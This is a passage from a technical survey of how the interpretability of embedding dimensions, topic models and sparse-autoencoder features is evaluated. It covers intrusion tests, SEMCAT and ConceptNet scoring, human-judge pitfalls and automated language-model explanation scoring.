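1. Sort the vocabulary by its values on the dimension, and take the λnⱼ highest and the λnⱼ lowest words.
2. Count the category's words in each of these two sets, and divide each count by nⱼ.
3. Keep the larger of the two results, expressed as a percentage.
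4. Repeat this for every category. The best result is the dimension's score.
5. Average the scores of all D dimensions.

In symbols, with Sⱼ for the set of words in the category and Vᵢ⁺ and Vᵢ⁻ for the words taken from the top and bottom,

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 · |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

IS⁻ᵢⱼ = 100 · |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁻(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

IS = (1/D) Σᵢ maxⱼ max(IS⁺ᵢⱼ, IS⁻ᵢⱼ)

Suppose a category of metals has 20 words and λ is 5. The program takes the 100 highest and 100 lowest words on a dimension. It finds 12 of the metals in the first set and one in the second, which is 60% and 5% of the category, and keeps the higher score, 60. For a category of tools with 80 words, it takes 400 words from each end and finds 28 tools at the top and 10 at the bottom, which gives a score of 35. If no other category scores higher than the metals, the dimension scores 60. If the embedding's only other dimensions score 15 and 9, the embedding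 scores 28, the average of the three.

Raising λ never lowers the score, because the longer list of inspected words contains the shorter one. With λ = 1, the metals would score 100 only if they were the 20 highest or 20 lowest words in the vocabulary. The researchers tried values from 1 to 10 and recommend 5.

### Scores for GloVe and for aligned spaces

They scored a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, an embedding made of random numbers, and two spaces derived from GloVe with one dimension per SEMCAT category. In the simpler space, a word's value on the "metals" dimension is the dot product of its GloVe vector and the average vector of the metals. The other space weights each GloVe dimension by how well it separates the metals from the rest of the vocabulary, based on the average and spread of each group's values.

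To see how much the choice of categories matters, they also repeated the scoring with random subsets of SEMCAT. These are the results with λ = 5:

| Embedding | 30 categories | 70 categories | 110 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 8.4 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Aligned by category averages | 30.3 | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| Aligned by separation | 38.9 | 59.0 | 71.3 |

GloVe scores much closer to the random embedding than to the aligned spaces, which fits the human tests, where judges found few of its intruders. The last method was scored on the same words that defined its dimensions, so its score of 71.3 isn't a fair test. The score is more useful as a reference point for an embedding in which every dimension has a theme on the list.

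GloVe's score rises by 1.4 points when the number of categories goes from 30 to 50, but only by 0.6 from 90 to 110. The researchers take this levelling off as a sign that 110 categories are nearly enough. But all the subsets come from SEMCAT, so the experiment provides little evidence about themes that SEMCAT lacks.

In the last row, the list has 30 categories, and only 27% of the aligned dimensions still have their own category on it. If those dimensions average 71.3, the others must average about 27 for the overall score to be 38.9. The dimensions have not changed, so a dimension with a clear theme can lose more than half its score just because its category is missing.

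### What the score measures

The score is a form of recall. It measures how much of the category is near one end of the dimension, but not how many of the words at that end belong to the category. If all 20 metals are among the 100 highest words, the dimension scores 100, although the other 80 words are not on the list. Those 80 could include the top five, which are the only ones of the 100 that a judge would see in an intrusion question. In principle, a dimension could therefore get a perfect score from SEMCAT even if every judge had to guess the intruder.

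One good reason to look beyond the first n words is that no list contains every word that fits its theme. An unlisted alloy among the metals would not make the dimension any less clear, but a program that only counts listed words would treat the alloy like an unrelated word.

Chance also raises the score. On a random dimension, the 455 highest-ranked words should include about 0.9% of a category with 91 words. The random embedding still scores 5.1 because the program keeps the best of 220 results, two for each category.

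Small categories are the most likely to produce a high score by chance. A category of 20 words reaches a score of 5 if one of its words is among the 100 highest or 100 lowest, which happens on 7.7% of random dimensions. A category of 91 words needs five words at the same end, which happens on about 0.3% of random dimensions. If ten of the 110 categories had 20 words, more than half of all random dimensions would score at least 5.

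An experiment with shortened categories fits this explanation. When the researchers kept only the 40% of each category's words closest to its centre, the random embedding's score rose from 5.1 to 6.7, while GloVe's fell from 12.0 to 8.9. The problem would be much worse with HyperLex. If every category had two words, a single chance match would give a dimension a score of 50, and about half of all random dimensions would have such a match.

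A dimension can also score low even though people can recognise its theme. Musil and Mareček found an ICA component of surnames of people called David, and Park and colleagues found a rotated dimension with "that", "which" and "when". Both would score poorly against SEMCAT, which has no list of such surnames and whose makers removed groupings by part of speech.

A similar problem arises when a dimension's theme is narrower than the category. Suppose a list of 90 cities includes 15 in India, and a dimension ranks those 15 above all other words. A judge would find the intruder at once, but the dimension scores only 15/90, or 17%, not much more than GloVe's average.

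### A medical version

*Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* describes the same score but takes its categories from the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large dictionary of biomedical terms. The Metathesaurus has 127 categories and covers nearly half of the 20,000 words in the paper's embeddings. The researchers dropped categories with fewer than 5 words as too specific and those with more than 250 as too general, which left 93 categories with an average of 62 words each.

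| Starting vectors | Original | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 8.6 | 9.9 | 18.1 |
| Skip-gram | 9.6 | 12.3 | 16.7 |

The order is the same as in the human test of Subramanian and colleagues, with SPINE first and the dense vectors last. But the table has no random embedding for comparison, and the 5.1 from the SEMCAT study can't be used instead, because the smaller vocabulary here makes chance matches more likely. If λ was 5 here too, a category of 20 words would give 18% of random dimensions a score of at least 5, compared with 7.7% in a vocabulary of 50,000. The scores of the dense embeddings, and perhaps of SPOWV as well, may therefore be close to chance.

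### Dimensions built from a thesaurus

Word lists can be used to create dimensions as well as score them. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) assigned each of GloVe's 300 dimensions a group of words from Roget's Thesaurus before training.

Roget's Thesaurus arranges words in a tree that branches from broad classes into narrow categories. The researchers started at the root and split every branch with more than 452 words into its sub-branches. When a category at the end of a branch was still too large, they kept its 452 most frequent words. This produced 566 groups, from which they removed the 259 smallest and then seven that consisted mostly of rare words.

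GloVe normally learns vectors whose products match the logarithms of how often words occur together. The new method adds a penalty for each word in a group, and the penalty shrinks as the word's value on the group's dimension grows. It directly affects only about 33,000 of the embedding's roughly 90 million values. Words outside the group can also get high values, as "army" and "soldiers" do on the "warfare" dimension, because GloVe still places related words near each other. This sometimes raises unrelated words too. On the "taste" dimension, "polish" ranks first, with "kraków" and "warsaw" further down, presumably because lower-casing the text had merged "polish" with "Polish".

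Şenel and colleagues scored the result on SEMCAT with a revised formula that allows for themes narrower than a category:

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 · max |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λn)| / n, for n from n_min to nⱼ

The program now tries every group size n from a chosen minimum up to the full category. For the dimension with 15 Indian cities, it can set n to 15, find all of them among the 75 highest words, and return 100. (As printed, the formula can go above 100, because with n = 5 all 25 inspected words could belong to a large category. The researchers presumably capped it.)

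The revision also makes scores depend more on luck. With λ = 5 and a minimum of 5, the program can check only 25 words at each end, and a single SEMCAT word among them earns 20 points. About 13% of the 50,000 words are in SEMCAT, so almost every random dimension has at least one. On roughly a quarter of random dimensions, two words at the same end share a category, which earns 40 points. A random embedding should therefore average about 25 or more, and GloVe's score of 29.23 is barely above that.

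The new embedding scored 65.19, but a much simpler one came close, with 64.95. Şenel and colleagues also took the product of each word's finished GloVe vector and the average vector of each Roget group, as in the simpler of the two SEMCAT-aligned spaces. They did the same with 300 randomly chosen words in place of the groups.

| Embedding | SEMCAT score, minimum 5 | SEMCAT score, minimum 10 | Semantic analogies solved |
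|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.23 | 19.22 | 78.94% |
| GloVe compared with 300 random words | 47.62 | 33.83 | 2.84% |
| GloVe compared with Roget averages | 64.95 | 54.02 | 12.35% |
| GloVe trained with Roget groups | 65.19 | 45.87 | 79.96% |

With the stricter minimum of 10, the simple comparison with Roget averages even scores higher than the new method. Training with the groups has the advantage of keeping the embedding just as good at analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "woman" as "king" does to "man". In the second row, the score rises by 18 points even though nobody chose the 300 words for their meaning. Each dimension there ranks the vocabulary by its product with one of those words, which seems to bring enough related words to the top to produce the gain.

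### Overlap between the lists, and a test with people

Scoring a Roget-trained embedding on SEMCAT is less circular than training and scoring with the same list. Şenel and colleagues describe the two sets of groups as independent because they come from different sources, but expect higher scores for concepts that appear in both. Many themes appear in both. The Roget groups include "food", "warfare" and "numbers in the abstract", and SEMCAT has categories for cooking, weapons and mathematics.

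This overlap gives the new method an advantage over methods that learn from text alone. The Roget method starts with 300 themes of the kind that people put on lists. If a text-only method finds a clear theme that is on neither list, the theme doesn't raise its SEMCAT score. Scoring the embeddings again without the shared concepts would show how much this matters, but the study did not do this.

An intrusion test avoids the problem, since judges can recognise any theme. The researchers wrote one five-word question for each dimension of the original and the Roget-trained GloVe, shuffled all 600 and gave them to five people. These are the numbers of intruders each person found, out of 300:

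| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 80 | 88 | 82 | 78 | 97 | 85 (28%) |
| Trained with Roget groups | 212 | 170 | 207 | 229 | 242 | 212 (71%) |

Guessing would yield about 60. The lowest result for the new embedding is far above the highest for the original. The gap of 42 percentage points is more than ten times its standard error, even if the five people's answers to each question are counted as one. The new dimensions are clearly easier for people to recognise.

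The human judges did not assess any of the five other methods that the study compares on SEMCAT, so the claim that the new method beats them by a large margin depends on the automatic score. In Luo and colleagues' test, judges found 94.80% of the intruders for one of the five, the improved version of OIWE, although the text, vocabulary and judges were different. A human test of all the methods could well produce a different ranking.

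In a later paper from the same group, *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022) write that the SEMCAT score correlates well with human judgement, citing the Roget study. This overstates the result, because people in that study judged only two embeddings, so the score had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck. A correlation across the 600 individual dimensions would be much stronger evidence. The researchers had a SEMCAT score and five human answers for each dimension, but they published only the averages.

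The 2022 paper does fix another weakness of the score. Because the original formula counts only the better end of each dimension, a dimension with a theme at both ends scores no higher than one with a theme at one end. The new method assigns a different concept to each end, such as "good" and "bad", so the researchers report separate averages for the top and the bottom. Assigning two concepts per dimension instead of one made the bottom ends much more interpretable and the top ends only slightly less so.

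### Labels from a knowledge base

A knowledge base offers many more groupings than SEMCAT. ConceptNet, for example, stores everyday facts as links between words, such as that a lemon is sour, and all the words linked to "sour" form a group. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues used ConceptNet to label the dimensions of three sparse embeddings they made from GloVe, each with 1,000 dimensions. They considered every concept that appears more than 40 times as the end point of a link. They describe ConceptNet as larger and richer than SEMCAT but also noisier.

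Their program compares the words that have non-zero values on a dimension with the words linked to each concept. It calculates normalised PMI, which was used earlier for words that occur together, from the number of words the dimension and the concept share. The concept with the highest value becomes the dimension's label, along with any near-equivalents, so a label might be "law, legal". If no concept has a positive value, the dimension gets no label.

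The best match among many concepts may be a coincidence, just as it may be among 110 categories. Balogh and colleagues therefore set aside 40% of each concept's words before choosing the labels, then check how many of these words have non-zero values on the labelled dimension. A concept that matched by chance should do poorly on words that weren't used to choose it.

They also measure how many of a dimension's 50 highest words are linked to its label, with more credit for links near the top, which the SEMCAT score leaves out. The harmonic mean of the two measures is between 0.07 and 0.12 for the three embeddings. A harmonic mean is never lower than the smaller of its two parts, so each embedding must have scored at most 0.12 on at least one measure. Raising the average number of non-zero values per word in one of the embeddings from 53 to 187 improved the recovery of unseen words but made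 the top words fit their labels less well, which a score based only on recall would miss.

A second method, which needs no labels, takes the ten words with the highest values on each dimension and ten random words with a value of zero, then counts the links separating the words within each set. The top words had shorter average paths than the random words in 66% to 73% of the dimensions, depending on the embedding, and longer ones in 24% to 30%. On one dimension with "china", "chongqing" and "wuhan" among its top words, the average path length was 1.84, compared with 3.40 for the random words. Dimensions with shorter paths also tended to have better-fitting labels, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.60.

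Both methods use ConceptNet, so their agreement is not independent evidence that people would recognise the themes, and Balogh and colleagues did not ask any judges. Some of their examples suggest that people would disagree with the methods. The program labelled a dimension "greek mythology" although its top words were "porgy", "tchaikovsky", "bluebeard", "falstaff" and "ariadne", which have more to do with opera. A judge who knows opera would see the theme, but the dimension would score low under the wrong label. The path method can also find a connection that people would not see when a word has two meanings. It connected "trad" to "volcanologist" by going from traditional music to rock, and from rock to geology.

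## What an intrusion score does not show

Researchers judge automated scores by how well they match human intrusion tests, but the human tests also have weaknesses. Judges can find the intruder even when the other words share no theme, or miss it when those words do share one. Even a correct verdict covers only a few words from each dimension and doesn't show whether the dimension is useful.

### Intruders that give themselves away

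In Murphy and colleagues' question about parts of a house, the intruder "quickly" is an adverb and the other five words are nouns. A judge can answer correctly without noticing that the five nouns belong together. "Quickly" would stand out just as much among unrelated nouns such as "pencil", "lawyer", "soup", "mountain" and "glove". Dimensions that merely group nouns can therefore raise an embedding's score.

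An intruder can also hide a bad word among the top words. Suppose four of a topic's top words belong together and the fifth doesn't. If the intruder is stranger still, every judge will pick it, and the topic gets the same perfect score as one with five related words. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, proposed showing the usual six words but asking workers to choose two that don't belong. The intruder should take one of the two choices. If the topic is coherent, the other choice should be scattered over the five top words, whereas a bad top word should attract most of the workers. The score is the entropy of these choices,

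H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share that falls on top word i. The published scores go up to 1, which suggests logarithms to base 5. On that scale, an even spread over the five words scores 1 and complete agreement on one word scores 0. If four workers in five choose the same word and the fifth chooses another, the score is 0.31.

Morstatter and Liu tried this on 185 LDA topics from 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Every worker found the intruder in the topics below, yet the new score separates them:

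| Choose-two score | Top words | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.202 | canada, canadian, north, ontario, http | shipping |
| 0.407 | river, highway, road, north, route | berea |
| 0.795 | design, engine, model, power, system | resynthesized |
| 1.000 | film, series, show, television, films | bubblegrunge |

In the first topic, "http" presumably attracted most of the second choices. Across all 185 topics, the rank correlation between the new score and ordinary precision was only 0.09, which Morstatter and Liu take as evidence that the two measure different things. However, some intruders were very easy to spot. An intruder needed a low probability in the tested topic but not a high one in another, so words as rare as "bubblegrunge" qualified. If easy intruders gave most topics near-perfect precision, precision would hardly vary, and its correlation with any other score would be low.

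The choose-two score also can't detect a topic with no theme. Five unrelated words would scatter the second choices as widely as five closely related ones, so "quickly" among the five random nouns above could get the highest possible result on both scores. The choose-two score's correlations with automated measures are also puzzling. It correlates at −0.844 with the average WordNet distance between the top words, as it should if closer words make a better topic. But its correlation with NPMI is also negative (−0.582), when it should be positive because NPMI is higher for more closely associated words.

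A more direct fix is to remove clues unrelated to meaning. A tester could match the intruder's part of speech to that of the top words, as Prouteau and colleagues matched its frequency. They also recommend controlling in advance how similar the intruder is to the top words, so that the test isn't harder for some models than for others.

Easy comparisons also inflate newer scores for neural network features. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature with perfect scores on two automated tests, in which a language model uses a description of the feature to recognise text that activates it. The feature activates on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest", but not on several other occurrences of these words in the same passages. The scores did not reflect this partly because the tests used random text as the non-activating examples, rather than text with a similar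 meaning, which would have been a harder comparison.

### Judges who agree on the wrong word

Judges who miss the intruder may not be guessing, although Chang and colleagues assumed they were. In one of their topics, with the top words "taxis", "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", seven of the eight judges picked the same wrong word. If eight people chose at random from six words, at least seven would agree on a word only about once in 6,800 questions.

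These judges probably recognised the political theme and reasonably decided that "taxis" didn't fit it. The topic still scored at most 0.125, below the chance level of 0.167. That is no better than the score of a topic without any theme, although four of this topic's five top words clearly belong together.

The workers in Subramanian and colleagues' study also agreed more often than they would have by guessing. Their precision on the original GloVe vectors was close to chance, yet at least two of the three workers agreed on 76% of the questions, and all three agreed on 22%. With uniform guessing, these figures would be 52% and 4%. Since the vote selected the intruder on only 23% of the questions, a majority must have picked the same real top word on at least 53% of them, compared with 42% if they had guessed.

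Some of these dimensions may resemble the "taxis" topic, with a theme and one bad word. In others, one word may have looked odd because it was rare or was the only adjective. Careless workers can also agree without reading anything, for example if they all see the words in the same order and click the first one. The published percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

People also agree on which item is the odd one out when nobody has planted an intruder. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), 12,340 people looked at sets of three pictures, drawn from 1,854 kinds of object, and chose the object least like the other two. There was no correct answer, but people's choices were consistent enough that an ideal model could predict about 68% of them, compared with 33% for random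 guessing.

Shared preferences of this kind don't change the average chance level, as long as the intruder is no more likely than the other words to look odd, but they make the scores of single topics less reliable. With six unrelated words, people might agree less than they did with three pictures. If they agreed as strongly, the intruder would be the preferred word in one meaningless topic out of six, and most judges would then find it. Among 50 meaningless topics, about eight would reach a precision of 0.5, compared with one or two if judges guessed independently. Asking several questions with different intruders would make the scores more reliable, but adding judges wouldn't, because they would share the preference.

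If intruders tend to look odder than top words, even the average score is too high. A tester can check this by replacing the top words with random ones, choosing the intruders by the usual rule, and measuring the precision judges achieve without any theme. Publishing how often judges picked each word would also help distinguish a topic with one bad word from a topic where all the judges guessed. The French test provided similar information by letting its 19 students mark several words or none.

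### What lies below the top words

An intrusion question tests a dimension using only words from its extreme end. In the 1,000-dimensional embedding of Murphy and colleagues, the average dimension has non-zero values for 1,818 words, so the five words in a question are less than 0.3% of them.

Words ranked below the top five can change the interpretation of a dimension. In the same embedding, "motorbike" has one of its five largest values on a dimension whose top five words are "attorney", "malpractice", "lawyer", "attorneys" and "lawyers". A judge who sees those five words will find the intruder easily and conclude that the dimension is about lawyers, which doesn't explain the large value for "motorbike". "Injury" and "accident" are eighth and ninth on the list, and Murphy and colleagues interpret the dimension as accidents and litigation.

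The theme shared by a dimension's highest-scoring items may also depend on which items the tester ranked. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model from 2018 that can represent a sentence as a vector with 768 dimensions, which they call neurons. Among Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values on neuron 221 are about the meaning of a song. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences begin with a date and describe an event. In novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

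To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read each set of ten sentences and look for a shared pattern. The readers didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both readers saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| with the highest values on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

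Readers found patterns in most sets of top sentences, but the patterns changed between collections, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. Random directions in the space produced patterns as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection are therefore often neighbours with something in common, even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere. They also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word within a single collection, but for only 1.9% across all four collections. Even 1.9% is far more than expected by chance, so some neurons encode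 something stable.

The readers had an easier task than finding an intruder. They could count a pattern as loose as "nature" or "very long sentences", and the most generous reader found almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest. An intrusion test might have rejected some of these patterns. But testers would have had to repeat it on several collections to discover that a clear pattern in one was missing from the next. For a word embedding, the equivalent would be to repeat the test on different parts of the vocabulary, such as everyday words and technical terms.

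Another fix is to sample from further down the ranking. For neural network features, testers can draw examples from each activation decile, or tenth of the activating examples ranked by strength. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, also include inputs that don't activate the neuron. They study image-recognition networks whose neurons have short descriptions such as "lizard". Earlier studies asked people whether the description fits the images that activate the neuron most. A "lizard" neuron that responds only to green lizards would pass that test, even though most lizards don't activate it.

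Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between the neuron's activation aᵢ on image i and the presence cᵢ of the described thing, over all N images:

ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample would cost less, but it might not contain any lizards. The researchers therefore use an automatic image classifier to guess which images contribute most to the sum, show people mostly those, and weight each answer to correct for the uneven selection. This cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

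Raters gave the wrong label about 13% of the time, which is a further problem when a concept is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 images show a lizard, one answer per image yields about 9 correct sightings and 129 false ones. Combining several answers, while accounting for the error rate and the concept's rarity, reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two methods lowered the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

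The same approach could work for word embeddings. One judge would name the theme of the top words, and others would mark which words from the rest of the ranking fit it. Unlike an intrusion test, this would require an agreed name for the theme.

### Themes that only some judges know

One dimension from Murphy and colleagues begins with "earnhardt", "speedway", "irl", "indy" and "racing". An American motor racing fan will see the theme at once. Someone who has never heard of the driver Dale Earnhardt or the Indy Racing League may pick "earnhardt" or "irl" as the intruder. Another dimension begins with "kreme", "pillsbury", "falafel", "brownie" and "pretzel". These words all relate to food, but the first two come from American brand names.

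Judges can also miss an intruder because they don't know the words, even when the dimension has a clear theme. Murphy and colleagues chose about 40,000 words to approximate the vocabulary of a university-educated English speaker, but their judges were crowd workers, who may not know them all. Removing proper nouns, as Chang and colleagues did, avoids only part of this problem.

Judges with relevant training can do the test on specialised text. The philosophy students recruited by Prouteau and colleagues found between 69% and 90% of the intruders in topics from philosophy of science journals, depending on the kind of model, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.69). No untrained people answered the same questions, so it isn't clear how much the training helped.

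Replacing judges with a count of how often words occur together may not solve the problem. Of the models in the same study, Top2Vec scored highest on an automated coherence measure but had the lowest precision, at 69%. BERTopic had the highest precision, at 90%, but the second-lowest coherence. Prouteau and colleagues suggest that such measures are less reliable in specialised fields, where many words are technical or abstract.

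People also differ in more than vocabulary. When Hebart and colleagues showed someone the same three pictures again, the consistency of the person's choices put the limit on prediction at 86%, compared with 68% across different people. Memory probably raised the first figure, because the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other sets. Even so, some of the disagreement between judges seems to come from stable differences in what they notice, which more careful answering wouldn't remove.

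Precision depends on the judges as well as the dimension, so researchers should report who the judges were. They can also ask the judges whether they know the words, as Hoyle and colleagues did, and report the score with and without the answers of those who don't. The score with all the answers estimates how readable a dimension is to people in general, and the other score estimates how readable it is to people who know the vocabulary.

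### Readable dimensions that are not useful

An embedding can be easy to interpret and still do badly at the tasks people use embeddings for. Suppose someone sorts 15,000 words into 3,000 groups of five closely related words, such as "dog", "dogs", "puppy", "puppies" and "hound". Each group gets its own dimension, where its members have the value 1 and all other words have 0. Judges would find nearly every intruder. But the cosine between two words would be 1 if they were in the same group and 0 otherwise, so "dog" would be no closer to "cat" than to "tax".

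Subramanian and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which every word has its own dimension. They call such vectors highly interpretable because each dimension stands for exactly one word, but the vectors would fail an intrusion test. Only one of the four top words for a dimension would have a value above zero, and the other three would be picked arbitrarily from thousands of words tied at zero.

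Real embeddings show a milder version of this conflict. The larger version of SPINE was easier to interpret but much worse at other tasks. NNSE was easiest to interpret with 300 dimensions but needed at least 1,000 to do well on tests of word meaning. Choosing the size by intrusion score alone would mean picking the weaker embedding.

Comparing different methods gives a similar result. Subramanian and colleagues tested word2vec and the two sparse embeddings made from it on seven tasks. The scores are percentages, except the word similarity score, which is a correlation multiplied by 100.

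| | word2vec | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders found | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
| Type of question | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sports news | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Structure of noun phrases | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

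SPINE led SPOWV by 33 points on intrusion, but SPOWV did better on five of the seven tasks. When both methods started from GloVe, SPINE did better on four of the seven. So readable dimensions don't necessarily make an embedding worse, but a large lead in intrusion precision is a poor predictor of how well the embedding will perform.

The test also scores each dimension separately, so it can't detect repetition. Ten nearly identical topics about physics could all pass. Prouteau and colleagues designed a second task, topic word mixing, to catch this. The judge sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the questions contain the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half combine the top four words from each of two similar topics. If the two topics overlap, the mixture is hard to recognise.

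Top2Vec did worst on intrusion but best on mixing, with an F1 score of 0.80 (F1 measures accuracy, and 1 is perfect). BERTopic did best on intrusion but was among the weaker models on mixing. The judges agreed much less on the mixing task, with a kappa of 0.27, so its ranking is less certain. Mixing scores also depend partly on coherence, since eight unrelated words from one topic can look like two topics.

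A coherent topic may also fail to measure the concept a researcher wants to study. For example, a topic with the top words "tax", "income", "rate" and "cut" might pick up news about company earnings as well as debates about tax policy. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, point out that social scientists commonly use topics as measurements and need to check that they capture the intended concepts. They found that social scientists carry out, or at least report, extensive checks less and less often, and they adapted the crowd-sourced tests of Chang and colleagues to check topics used as measurements.

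An intrusion test also doesn't show whether a model uses a dimension. To find out, a researcher has to change the dimension and observe what the model does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and scored each one for interpretability and usefulness. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which other texts would activate it. To score usefulness, they strengthened a feature while the model was writing, which is called steering. A language model then rated whether the text expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

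The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the autoencoders with the fewest active features. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions of the next word, the correlation was about zero. Their interpretability score isn't an intrusion test, so the result for intrusion precision could differ, but both measures give higher scores to features whose activating examples have an obvious theme.

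A feature can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many settings, these features scored about as well on an automated interpretability test as features from the trained models, especially when the models were large. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell close to chance.

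Features from a randomised network may score well because the network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates on that word alone. Such a feature is very easy to describe, and the features from the randomised models did tend to activate on only one or a few words. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the interpretability score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend running the same test on a randomised network as a routine baseline, and measuring separately how abstract the features are.

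## From words to the features of neural networks

A word embedding has few enough dimensions for people to test a good sample of them by hand. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now train on the internal activations of language models, have far more dimensions, called latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate that covering Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for two of Google's models, would take tens of millions of explanations. Larger models could need hundreds of millions or billions. Murphy and colleagues paid one cent per answer and collected three answers per question. At that rate, asking one question about each of ten million latents would cost $300,000.

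The network's own neurons are fewer, but most of them activate in unrelated contexts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

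where the d's are learned directions, m is many times the length of x, and only a few of the z's are above zero. The standard training objective is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the approximation. NNSE minimises nearly the same expression, with word counts in place of activations.

Each z is a latent. An embedding dimension gives every word one fixed value, but a latent has a value for every token (a word or part of a word) in every text, so "bank" may activate it in one sentence and not in another. The tester therefore has to rank passages of text instead of the words in a vocabulary.

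### Testing a description of the latent

Most researchers have one language model describe each latent and another test the description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this method for the neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, using GPT-4 for both jobs:

1. Show GPT-4 texts on which the neuron activates, with the strength at each token, and ask for a short description.
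2. Give GPT-4 only the description and ask it to predict the strength at every token of a set of texts. This step is called simulation.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all the tokens.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "my two dogs slept" are 0, 0, 9 and 1. The simulator might predict 0, 0, 8 and 0 from the description "words for pets", which gives a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activations. It might predict 0, 0, 0 and 8 from "words about sleep", which gives a correlation of −0.23.

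GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Even a high score does not guarantee that a description is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had explained best by its own assessment. When they used the descriptions to predict when a neuron activates, the precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not happen.

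Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads the description and decides whether a whole text activates the latent. In fuzzing, the scorer sees each text with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the ones that activate the latent. For a latent described as words for the tight end position in American football, the scorer in detection should answer yes to a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski. In fuzzing, it should answer yes to that sentence only if the marks are on "tight end", and no to a sentence about coaches with a mark on "about".

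EleutherAI, the research group that developed these methods, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes simulation and EleutherAI's system as the two dominant methods in current practice. Their scores don't always agree, since across 600 features the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection.

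O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar method on embeddings of whole scientific abstracts. One model labelled each latent from the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. A second model read the label and rated its confidence that the latent would activate on each of six other abstracts. The median correlation between these ratings and the actual activations was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the autoencoder. Each latent's correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only six abstracts.

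### Is the latent unclear, or the description?

A low score can mean that the latent has no theme or that the first model described a clear theme badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that some of the latents that best solved various classification tasks had incorrect automatic descriptions.

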